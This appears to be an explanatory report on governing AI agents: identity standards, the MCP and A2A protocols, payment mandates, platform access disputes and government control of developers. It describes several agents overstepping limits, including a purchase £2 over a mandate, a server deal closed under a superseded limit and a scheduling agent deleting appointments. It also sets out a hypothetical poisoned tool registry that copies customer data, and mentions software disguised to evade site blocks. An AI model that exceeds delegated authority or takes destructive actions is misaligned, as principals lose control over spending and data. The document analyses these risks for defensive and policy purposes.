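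The design also shifts the problem of the missing issuer to merchants, who would have to decide which registries to trust. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin without new laws, since existing standards already cover most of the parts. That may be enough to start the system, but a registry that accepted false names would have little reason to improve unless large merchants, payment networks or a regulator stopped accepting its identifiers.

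Agents are also harder to identify than people because an operator can copy an agent along with its credential and run a thousand copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee one agent per identity without tying the credential to particular hardware. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to record which agents descend from which, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

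Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, are discussing Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents that browse websites as a person would. An agent signs its requests, so a site can admit it while blocking anonymous scrapers. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent but does not show whether a shopper authorised a purchase. South and Otsuka and colleagues both warn that the web could divide into one part for recognised agents and another for everyone else. The institutions that decide which signatures count would then have considerable power over who can use the web.

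### What MCP and A2A standardise

Once an agent has proved its identity, it and the system it is contacting still need to be able to process each other's messages. Without a common protocol, developers have to write separate software for every pairing of an agent product with a tool. If ten products each had to work with fifty tools, that would mean 500 connections. With a common protocol, developers adapt each product and each tool once, for a total of 60 adaptations.

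Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. The owner of a tool runs a server that lists what the tool can do. The application around the agent connects to the server, and the model decides when to call the tool. The application can still block the call, so the organisation deploying the agent can use it to enforce its own rules.

In April 2025, Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to let agents work together. An agent's operator publishes an agent card, which describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, assign a task, follow its progress and receive the result. Neither operator has to reveal its agent's instructions, tools or plans.

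| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | An agent and a tool or data source | Two agents |
| What it standardises | Finding out what a tool can do, calling it and getting a result | Describing an agent, giving it a task and getting progress reports and results |
| What it leaves to others | Whether the tool is safe, and whether the principal permits this use of it | Whether the card is true, how much authority to pass on, and who pays if the task goes wrong |

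*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that trust is harder to standardise than the way a tool describes its abilities, which is easy. Volunteers' tools vary in quality, and companies still rely on isolating them, keeping records and requiring approvals. MCP also doesn't fully specify what happens behind the tool's server. South notes that the server often has to log in to another service, such as a customer database, and that developers usually write their own software for this. An agent can therefore have a carefully limited token for the server while the server has broad access to the database.

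A2A lets companies keep how their agents work secret, so competitors can cooperate without revealing their methods. But this secrecy also makes failures harder to investigate, and Xiong and colleagues expect companies to need fuller records than the protocol guarantees. Since March 2026, operators have been able to sign their agent cards. A signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest operator can still sign a false description.

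Companies use both protocols widely despite these gaps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant on its devices, with the agents inside other companies' apps. Google and PayPal are building a payment system on top of A2A that adds the signed payment mandates the protocol lacks.

### Who governs the protocols

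MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the AAIF in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP at the start, and A2A moved there from another part of the Linux Foundation on 17 August 2026. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists the eight founding members at the top level, which costs $350,000: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

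*Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October. Influence has not spread as widely. Nalley, an Amazon employee who chairs the governing board, explains that each of the eight top members appoints one person to the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the working groups. This arrangement keeps any one company from changing a protocol to suit itself, but it does less to protect merchants, consumers and small developers if all eight companies have the same interest.

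At a conference in October, the foundation took on four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026). The projects cover reusable skills for agents, access to models, training environments and isolated spaces for running software. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies want the whole set of technologies to be open, not just one protocol (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

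Yet the foundation, like other standards bodies, has little power over agents already in use. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* emphasises that companies could adopt MCP and A2A without a licence, a certificate or any duty to govern how people use them. That freedom helped the protocols spread. Nalley mentions conformance tests among the planned improvements. These could give the foundation more influence if large buyers refused products that failed them.

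Other institutions are working on the missing identity rules. An Agentic AI Foundation working group, led by people from IBM and SAP, is working on portable identities and how agents pass permissions to each other. The OpenID Foundation is developing a common security profile for companies, called IPSIE, and a standard way for one system to check with another whether to allow an action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are mostly voluntary, has published a concept paper on agent identity. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an agent standards initiative in February 2026.

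In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, drafts and guidelines with what agents need. They judged only SPIFFE ready for use. It identifies a running program but does not specify what the program may do. They rated OAuth, MCP, A2A and the OpenID Foundation's proposals as partial solutions, and found that NIST's paper gave no guidance on implementation. SAML, an older standard for company logins, failed their assessment because it is designed for a person using a browser. The ratings reflect the researchers' judgment and not a test of working systems, but it is plausible that the standards are strongest at recognising software and weakest at following authority through several organisations.

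#### Cooperation and competition between AI companies

PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (November 2026) reported that rival AI companies were creating protocols together so that their agents could communicate. A2A already gives agents a common way to exchange messages, so how much the new protocols add will depend on whether the companies also agree on identity and permissions.

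In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released a standard they had built together, MCP Apps, which lets a tool display forms, charts and other interactive elements inside a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude both support it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral status with making the cooperation possible. This was an easy case, because both companies gained from the standard and neither had to give up customers.

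The companies cooperated less when a standard affected who would control access to customers. In June 2026, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Snowflake and ServiceNow backed Agentic Resource Discovery, a standard that lets an employee find all of a company's AI tools from a single application. Citing The Information, 李 reports in *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI* that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first supporters. According to The Information, this is because OpenAI and Anthropic want employees to start in ChatGPT and Claude, while the older software companies want employees to start in their products.

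### One standard or several

A single standard saves work and can set minimum requirements for every agent, such as naming its principal before it spends money. With several standards, an operator can choose the least demanding one. OpenAI argues that without common conventions, agents will end up in incompatible silos that limit both portability and safety. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter, but the problem it describes is real.

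Translation between standards can also lose safety information. South describes gateways that exchange a detailed agent token for the simple key that an older system accepts. This lets companies keep their old systems. But the older system receives neither the agent's name nor its spending limit, so the gateway has to enforce every restriction itself and keep the only complete record.

One argument against a single standard is that people get stuck with its weaknesses. In the World Economic Forum article, Shikiar recalls that American payment companies kept magnetic-stripe cards, which did not secure individual transactions, for years after other countries had adopted chips. Every shop had equipment for the old cards, so no bank could fix the problem alone. Agent protocols could become just as hard to replace once millions of companies depend on them.

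Customers can also get locked in to a supplier even when the protocol is open. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, points out that an agent gradually learns its user's preferences and gains access to their bank, email and calendar. A2A might let the agent deal with any shop, but it doesn't let the user transfer those preferences and permissions to a competitor's agent. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, wants regulators to use competition law and interoperability rules. To reduce lock-in, such rules would need to cover the agent's memory and permissions as well as its messages.

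#### When an attacker compromises a shared tool registry

The danger of a single point of failure is clearest with tool registries, where agents find tools much as phone users find apps in a store. Suppose an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account and replaces a popular tool with a version that copies customers' data. Agents at 10,000 companies use the tool, and the registry takes two hours to remove it.

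| Arrangement | Companies exposed | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One registry serves everyone and removes the tool after 2 hours | 10,000 | 20,000 company-hours |
| Five separate registries serve 2,000 companies each, and only one lists the bad version, for 2 hours | 2,000 | 4,000 company-hours |
| Five registries copy each other's listings, one removes the bad version after 2 hours and four after 24 hours | 10,000 | 196,000 company-hours |

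The numbers are invented, but they show that having several registries can make an attack much less harmful or much worse. Separate registries contain the attack if each one checks new versions independently. If they copy each other automatically, they spread the bad version as widely as a single registry would, and four more operators have to notice the problem. Removing the tool from the catalogue does not protect a company whose agent has already installed it, unless the agent's software checks for withdrawals.

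A sensible compromise is for several organisations to run registries that share a common format, so that agents can use any registry and operators can exchange warnings. Each operator would decide separately whether to list a new version of a tool, but would suspend a tool as soon as another operator reported an attack, and then investigate. A false report could briefly block a good tool, so publishers would need a quick way to appeal.

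Companies can reduce their exposure by allowing agents to use only tool versions that staff have tested. A publisher's signature helps if an attacker breaks into the registry, but not if the attacker has the publisher's key. Companies should also limit what each tool's token can access, so that a bad version of a translation tool cannot read payment records.

This arrangement doesn't protect against a flaw in the common format. MCP's anonymous registration, for example, was a weakness in the protocol's design, so more registries would not have removed it. The AAIF can publish a correction, but each company has to install it, and some will take months. Meanwhile, large merchants and tool providers could refuse connections that use the faulty version, as long as they give smaller companies enough warning to update.

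## Controlling what agents may spend and which markets they may enter

An agent that buys things needs a source of money and a seller that will accept its orders. The institutions that control either one can govern the agent without inspecting its model or finding its developer. If a bank declines a payment, the purchase stops, whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or did exactly what its principal wanted.

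Banks and marketplaces can also set conditions that go beyond the payment. Card networks already do this by contractually requiring businesses that handle card data to follow a set of security rules called PCI DSS. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), participants in a June discussion expected agents to need a similar certificate before most merchants would accept them.

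Controlling an agent's money does little to prevent harm that requires no spending, such as leaking a customer's records. A bank or marketplace may also exclude an agent for commercial reasons, and the agent's user may have nowhere to appeal.

### A card payment £2 over the limit

An example from the same discussion shows how hard even a simple limit is to enforce. A shopper authorises an agent to spend up to £200 on a product, and the agent finds one for £202. If the shopper pays by card, five organisations handle the order:

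1. The AI company's software records the shopper's mandate and could block any order above £200. But if the limit appears only in the chat, the language model may treat £202 as close enough.
2. The merchant receives the order. It can refuse every agent, this agent or this order, but it cannot enforce the £200 limit unless the agent passes the mandate on.
3. The merchant's bank forwards the payment request. It can reject the request, and it can stop serving a merchant whose customers complain too often.
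4. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request to the shopper's bank. It can block the agent's access to the network and set rules for all the banks and merchants that use it.
5. The shopper's bank approves or declines the payment. It can apply its own spending cap, but it sees only the payment request and the account, and nothing of the shopper's conversation with the agent.

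All five could stop the payment, but only the AI company knows the limit.

If the merchant won't refund a payment, the shopper can ask their bank for a chargeback, in which the bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank under the network's rules. The merchant can contest this with evidence, and if the two banks cannot agree, the network that wrote the rules settles the dispute.

Chargebacks give merchants some reason to respect a mandate, though perhaps not enough. Suppose a merchant makes £40 on an order that is £2 over the limit, but loses the £162 it paid for the product plus a £15 fee if the shopper wins a dispute. Accepting such orders is profitable as long as fewer than about 18% of them end in a lost dispute, and few shoppers would bother to dispute £2.

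The shopper's bank also has trouble distinguishing fraud from legitimate purchases by agents. Card companies have used software to assess payments since the 1980s, when American Express introduced Authorizer's Assistant. Later systems learned to recognise unusual behaviour from the way people behave. Davidovic and Tourpe, quoted in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, warn that such models become ineffective when agents start the payments. A burst of purchases at machine speed used to suggest fraud, but may now come from an honest customer's agent. The participants in the June discussion knew of no satisfactory solution. For now, banks have to decline some legitimate orders or let through more fraudulent ones, unless someone tells them which payments come from authorised agents.

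### What Mastercard, Visa and Google verify

Mastercard, Visa and Google have each built a system that supplies some of this missing information. All three systems date from 2025, and Mastercard's and Visa's have handled real purchases since December of that year, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) by GLEIF, the foundation that runs a worldwide system of identifiers for companies.

Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with an "agentic token" that ties the card to a particular agent. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card. A companion feature, Verifiable Intent, provides evidence of what the cardholder approved.

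Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works earlier, when the agent reaches the shop's website. The agent signs its requests, as with Web Bot Auth, and the shop can check whether Visa recognises the agent. Visa's partners include Stripe and Cloudflare, which filters unwanted traffic for many websites.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the mandate, in which the user either confirms one specific purchase or signs rules under which the agent may buy later without asking. In both cases, AP2 is designed to link the user's instruction to the payment in a record that nobody can later deny.

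| System | What it verifies | Who decides which agents take part |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | This agent may use this card | Mastercard, then the cardholder's bank and the merchant |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | This request comes from an agent that Visa recognises | Visa, then the merchant |
| Google's AP2 | The user signed a mandate that covers this purchase | No single body: each merchant and payment company decides which mandates to accept |

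A signed AP2 rule with a £200 maximum would let the merchant's software reject the order for the £202 product. Proof of the agent's identity would not prevent the order, because the user's authorised agent is the one placing it. If the user had to confirm the specific purchase instead, they could decide whether the extra £2 mattered, but they would have to be available whenever the agent found something.

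AP2 spreads the decision about admission among more parties, but the card networks have more power to enforce theirs. A merchant that breaks a card network's rules can lose the ability to take cards, while one that ignores AP2, a Google protocol, loses only some potential customers.

### Stablecoin payments over x402

An agent can also pay without a card, for example with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. The x402 standard lets agents pay for things on the web, often with stablecoins. It is named after 402, the web's little-used code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid page or data, the website replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, and the website checks the payment and delivers the page or data.

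| | Card | Stablecoin over x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse before payment | The AI company, the merchant, both banks and the card network | The agent's wallet software, the seller and any company that processes the payment for the seller |
| Who can return the money afterwards | The merchant by refund, or the shopper's bank by chargeback | The seller by refund |
| Who decides a dispute | The card network, and then a court | A court, if the buyer can identify the seller |

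Some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins at a particular address. This can stop a thief from spending them, but it doesn't by itself return them to the buyer.

Sellers of very cheap items benefit from payments that buyers cannot reverse. If a website charges one cent for a piece of data, a single $15 dispute fee would cancel the revenue from 1,500 sales. The buyer's main protection is keeping little money in the wallet. An agent with $20 in its wallet can lose no more than $20, so x402 suits small data purchases much better than a $2,000 order from an unfamiliar shop.

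The Clifford Chance participants heard about a demonstration in which an agent used AP2 to find something to buy and x402 to pay for it. A mandate, which is a signed limit on what an agent may spend, can reduce the risk of a wrong payment. But it only helps before the money moves, and it does not create a right to a refund.

An AI agent cannot own assets under existing law, so a court may not recognise a transfer recorded on a blockchain between two wallets if no person or company owns either wallet.

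Agents have reportedly made more than 150 million x402 payments. By June 2026 the volume had fallen considerably, and participants questioned whether rewards for early users had inflated it. Big payment companies are still moving into stablecoins, and GLEIF cites reports from June that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were working on a joint platform. The platform could bring some card protections to stablecoins, but it could also let the same few companies decide which agents may use cards or stablecoins.

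### The server purchase that exceeded its limit

A mandate can also be out of date. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent closed the deal under its old limit of $20,000 after the buying company had cut it to $10,000. Suppose the price was $15,000. Four institutions might have caught the error:

| Institution | What it needed to know | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
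| Buying company | That its agent was still negotiating under the old limit | Interrupt the agent, or make it check its limit again before closing |
| Marketplace | That the buyer had not confirmed the final price | Ask for confirmation, or allow a period for cancellation |
| Seller | That the agent's $20,000 limit was no longer valid | Check the limit before accepting |
| Buyer's bank | The new limit | Decline a payment above $10,000 |

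The bank is the least useful of the four here, because controlling an agent's money doesn't necessarily mean controlling what the agent can promise. Businesses often receive an invoice after they agree to a purchase, so the bank may see nothing until the company already owes the money. If the bank then declined the payment, the company would still owe $15,000 to an angry supplier.

A signed mandate might even have made the company's position worse, because the seller could produce a genuine signature for $20,000. That signature would prove only what the company allowed on the first day, even if the limit had changed by the time the deal closed.

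#### The cost of a fresh check

Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every consequential action, especially after a delay. If an automatic check takes a tenth of a second, checking an agent that closes 1,000 deals a day would take 100 seconds a day. An employee who spent two minutes confirming each deal would need more than 33 hours. If the employee confirmed only deals worth over $10,000, and there were 20 of those a day, the work would take 40 minutes.

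An automatic check before every deal therefore takes few resources, and the company can save human review for the largest deals. It still has to decide what happens when its access-management system is down. Stopping the agent could mean missing a good deal, while using the last known limit could repeat the original mistake.

A fresh check also works only if someone has already corrected the limit. If the company had noticed its mistake only after the deal closed, the purchase would still have passed the check.

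#### The cost of a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period covers that case, but it delays every deal. Suppose a marketplace holds each server order for 24 hours. If the seller borrows at 8% a year, waiting an extra day for a $15,000 payment costs it about $3.30. Now suppose one deal in 200 is unauthorised, sorting out each one costs $3,000, and buyers notice 60% of them within the day. The delay then saves an average of $9 per deal, which is more than it costs.

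For a $50 keyboard, the same delay would make little sense. If a mistaken order cost $10 to sort out, the average saving would be three cents. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a marketplace should set a minimum order value for cooling-off periods. Individual sellers have little reason to offer them, because the seller bears the delay while the buyer gets most of the benefit.

Free cancellation is also easy to abuse. A buyer's agent could order servers from ten sellers at once, compare their final terms and cancel nine of the orders. A small cancellation fee would discourage this. The marketplace should also notify a person or a separate system at the buying company when the cancellation period begins. If only the agent receives the notice, it may let the period pass, because it still has the old limit.

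### What financial authorities asked for in 2026

Financial authorities addressed the same problems in several publications between April and July 2026:

- In April, the IMF published the note by Davidovic and Tourpe.
- On 30 June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave a speech to central bankers.
- On 3 July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).
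- On 14 July, the UK Treasury published a plan by independent advisers known as AI Champions and opened a consultation on payment law.

None of these publications imposed new duties. Davidovic and Tourpe state that their IMF note aims to frame questions, not prescribe policy, although PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* describes it as a call for regulators to require verifiable identities for agents. Singapore's framework is not regulatory guidance either, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

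| | Consent | Liability | Closed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF note | Mandates, with fixed rules to enforce them | Unresolved | Reviews protocols that could connect different agents and payment systems |
| Breeden | Needs a secure method, especially for several transactions | Needs rules for errors, fraud and disputes | Authorities should avoid walled gardens |
| SAFR | Check each action before it happens | Keep records for review and remedies | Could work within open or closed systems |
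| UK plan | Standard ways to identify and authenticate agents | Clear legal rules and ways to settle disputes | Technical standards that work across companies |

#### Consent to purchases the user has not seen

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) gives "refill my fridge" as an example of what people might ask an agent to do. If a user allows £80 a week for this, a single approval covers up to £4,160 of spending over a year. The user cannot know what the agent will buy or where, so this is much weaker consent than approving a basket of groceries.

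SAFR would put a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. The agent must declare what it is about to do, and the system then checks the agent's authority and assesses the action. A £76 grocery order would pass, but a second order in the same week would fail because it exceeded the limit. The framework also covers when a person should step in, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. Breeden considers it unrealistic to involve a person in every action.

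The checkpoint would have caught the server purchase too, if it read the company's current limit. But it cannot correct a mandate that was unwise from the start. Clifford Chance's participants contrasted a narrow instruction, such as paying for a train when the user boards it, with a broad one to find the best price. They doubted that consumers would understand what a broad mandate allows and didn't expect longer disclosures to help. Companies might offer standard mandates instead, which would be clearer but would leave agents less able to do anything unusual.

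#### Who pays for a mistake

SAFR's records could show what happened, but someone still has to decide who pays. The AI Champions, in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), want clear rules on who is responsible when agents make transactions. They propose that industry draft the standards first, perhaps with a neutral body bringing the companies together, and that the government change the law where necessary. The government has accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to the UK government's *AI adoption plan financial services* (2026).

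Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments* (2026) explains that the Treasury's consultation asked whether existing rules on authentication, consent and unauthorised payments still work for agents. Companies had until 6 October to reply. Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* adds that the Treasury expects to replace parts of the legislation with rules made by the Financial Conduct Authority. A regulator can usually amend its own rules faster than Parliament can amend a law, which would be useful while the technology is changing quickly.

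GLEIF sees less need for new law. It argues that existing law can assign responsibility, but that reliable evidence of who authorised what is missing. GLEIF would benefit from this conclusion, since it proposes credentials for agents based on its own company identifiers. But the June discussion partly supports its argument. Under UK rules, choosing a product for someone is generally not a regulated activity, while initiating a payment is. An operator whose agent initiates payments therefore has to be authorised or work through an authorised company, and participants thought that existing rules could handle a consumer's purchase under a clear mandate.

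The harder cases are those where the agent obeys its mandate and still runs up a huge bill. Participants expected some of the first lawsuits to be about agents that spend heavily while pursuing a legitimate goal. They also worried that banks would end up paying for other companies' failures, because financial regulators can reach banks more easily than AI companies.

A better rule would assign the loss to whichever company had the information to prevent it. If the AI company recorded a £200 limit and let its agent spend £202, it should pay. If the merchant received the signed limit and took the order anyway, it should pay. The shopper's bank should be responsible only if it knew the limit or ignored some other warning. This rule would reward companies for passing on mandates, but only if the law also stopped companies from escaping liability by refusing to receive the information.

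#### Avoiding closed systems

Breeden worries that AI companies and payment systems will each develop protocols for their own agents, so that a shopper might need one company's agent for some shops and another's for the rest. The Clifford Chance participants thought this was already happening, with closed systems winning customers while open protocols struggled to attract enough users. They compared this to open banking, the effort to let customers share their bank data with other companies. They thought that effort had stalled partly because of competing standards and banks' reluctance to cooperate.

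The Bank of England leads a partnership that is designing the UK's next-generation retail payment system, and Breeden wants that system to support payments by agents. A shared system could give smaller AI companies a way to pay that doesn't depend on a rival's wallet, but it would not require shops to admit their agents.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's disputes with two AI companies show how much power a shop has over which agents may enter. The first is over Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's agent can search for products on Amazon and buy them. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025.

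Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* sets out each company's case as it stood that month. Amazon alleged that Comet got around its defences against automated software and posed as a person using Google's Chrome browser. It also complained that Comet exposed customers to security risks and generated views of adverts that no person had seen, which were expensive to filter out. Perplexity replied that Comet was the customer's authorised representative and that Amazon was trying to control how people could use software to shop.

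The legal dispute is over whether a customer's permission is enough for Comet to use the customer's Amazon account as the customer could. If Amazon can forbid a kind of software even when the customer has authorised it, Comet was trespassing, which is how Amazon described it. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon earns revenue from advertisements that agents largely ignore, and Perplexity's chief executive has predicted that advertising margins will fall because agents work for users instead of advertisers.

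Perplexity's record weakened its case for trust. Cloudflare had reported that Perplexity used disguised software to get past websites' blocks, and Reddit accused it of copying users' posts on a large scale. Even if Perplexity hid its agents improperly, it could still be right that customers should be able to use an agent.

Similar arguments followed when Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in 2026. Amazon complained that Meta had never asked for access, that Muse did not identify itself and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta answered that it keeps those details in secure storage that the AI model never reads. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amazon enforced its position through its terms of service and technical blocks. A shop can shut out an agent this way without a court ruling, so the AI company has to negotiate, comply or go to court itself.

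Amazon's terms require an agent to include a short piece of text in its web requests, and Muse does not include it. The Infosecurity Magazine article compares this requirement to people stating their names at an unguarded door. Any program can copy the text or leave it out, so the rule mostly identifies agents whose makers are willing to comply. If every shop writes its own version of the rule, AI companies will also have to adapt their agents to each one.

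### Should users decide for whom an agent acts and platforms where?

Chaffer proposes a compromise in which the user's delegation would establish whom an agent acts for, but the agent would still need a platform's permission to operate there. Amazon would have to accept that Muse represents a customer, but could still keep it out.

In the Muse dispute, this rule would give Amazon what it wants. A customer's right to appoint an agent has little value if the agent cannot use the shop. Chaffer calls this problem "agentic inequality", meaning that two agents with the same authorisation can do very different things because only one has access. To prevent this, Chaffer wants open standards for fair access that still take account of platforms' security concerns.

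UK payment rules show that a platform doesn't need the final say over who acts for its customers. The regulator decides which companies are fit to make payment requests, the customer chooses one, and the bank generally has to accept that company's requests, although it can refuse for specific reasons such as suspected fraud. But the argument for compulsory access is stronger for banks than for shops, because the money in an account belongs to the customer, whereas Amazon owns its shop.

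It is also stronger for a large platform than a small one. If a local bookshop refuses an agent, the agent's user can buy the book elsewhere, but a dominant marketplace that does the same may cut the user off from many independent sellers who would have accepted the order. Clifford Chance's participants expected merchants, more than consumers, to determine which agents people can use. They pointed to Apple, whose own assistant, Siri, is the only one that works fully across its phones.

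The boundary between "for whom" and "where" is also unclear when the agent runs in the user's own browser. A blind shopper might use an agent to read a page aloud and press the buttons. Amazon could regard the agent as automated software that needs permission, while the shopper could see it as a screen reader. Chaffer's rule doesn't specify when a person's tool counts as a separate visitor to the site.

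The compromise would work better if large platforms had to give reasons for excluding an agent and apply the same conditions to their own agents. Amazon could then require every agent to identify itself, avoid sharing customers' passwords with its developer and limit how often it loads a page, but Amazon could not reject a rival's agent for comparing prices if its own assistant did the same.

Such conditions would also make Amazon's motives easier to judge. Most of Amazon's stated security objections would disappear if Muse identified itself with a signature, used a limited token instead of the customer's password and paid through a card network that recognised it. If Amazon then admitted Muse, the block would have pushed Meta to build a safer agent. If Amazon still refused, competition authorities would have good reason to ask whether it was protecting its customers or its advertising revenue.

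## Dividing control between companies and governments

Governments have the widest authority over AI agents but little direct control of them, so they mostly give orders to the companies that build and run them. A competition authority might one day order Amazon to admit Muse, Meta's shopping agent, but it could not make Muse identify itself, because only Meta can change how Muse works. Each shopper decides what Muse may buy.

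### What each party can do

A developer trains the model behind an agent. Meta both develops and deploys Muse, but many organisations rent a model from a developer and build their own agents on it.

| | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model, block some kinds of request, suspend access | Sees little of what an agent does inside a customer's systems |
| Deploying organisation | Set permissions, supervise the agent, switch it off | Cannot retrain a rented model or stop anyone else's agents |
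| Government | Require safety measures, inspect, forbid, punish | Usually needs a company to carry out its orders |

Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent starts deleting appointments. The clinic can cut off the agent's calendar access within seconds, but this protects only the clinic. The developer can train the model to ask before it deletes anything, which protects every customer but may take weeks. A government can make all developers test for such behaviour, though lawmakers may need years to pass the rule.

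A developer's most drastic power is to suspend a model, which stops every agent that runs on it, including those that work well. An organisation that depends on one model should therefore have a second ready and test its agents on that model in advance.

Developers can block particular uses with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many probably harmless computer-security requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This choice took some control away from deploying organisations. A bank's security team might need to ask the model to find flaws in the bank's own software, but an attacker could send the same request, and the classifier can't easily tell them apart. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted defenders Claude Mythos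 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

### Why governments act through companies

Few companies develop leading models, and most people use those models over the internet without receiving a copy. An order to one developer can therefore affect more agents than orders to thousands of deploying organisations. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough to fall under California's main AI safety law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Only OpenAI was also known to have enough revenue to face the law's strictest duties.

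A government also needs legal authority over these companies, and in the United States that authority is incomplete. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order states it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The legal publication Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

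A government request can have much the same effect as an order. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government picking the customers (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers go along because resisting would hurt them more than complying. A company that complies with a request has no formal decision to appeal.

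*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that the government had still not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. American export rules on encryption worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the key lengths at which controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

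#### When anyone can download the model

Controlling a model through its developer no longer works once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The developer cannot suspend these copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A government can still order the developer to stop distributing the model, but the order does not affect copies that people already have.

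The deploying organisation then holds the developer's powers as well as its own. This is manageable if the organisation is a hospital, because a regulator can locate and fine it. But a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers has no supplier that could cut off its access.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points. For example, a government could act before the developer publishes the weights, or restrict the computing power that large copies need. US law may limit such controls. Export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and that exemption seems to fit downloadable weights well. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*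 that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans.

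| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Anthropic withdraws both models within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter containing the order |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the order in a federal court |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
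| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. Accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. The controls were in place for 18 days, and access returned the day after Commerce lifted them.

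#### A missing identity check turned a partial ban into a total one

The order passed quickly from one company to the next. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Anthropic's models, to revoke access for all users in all regions. Each company could switch the models off but could not sort users by nationality.

A quick but imperfect nationality check would not have solved this. If a model had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly let 1% of them through, a million people would still have access that the order forbade, and the developer could be liable for each of them. Withdrawing the model from everyone was the only safe way to comply with a ban on any foreign access.

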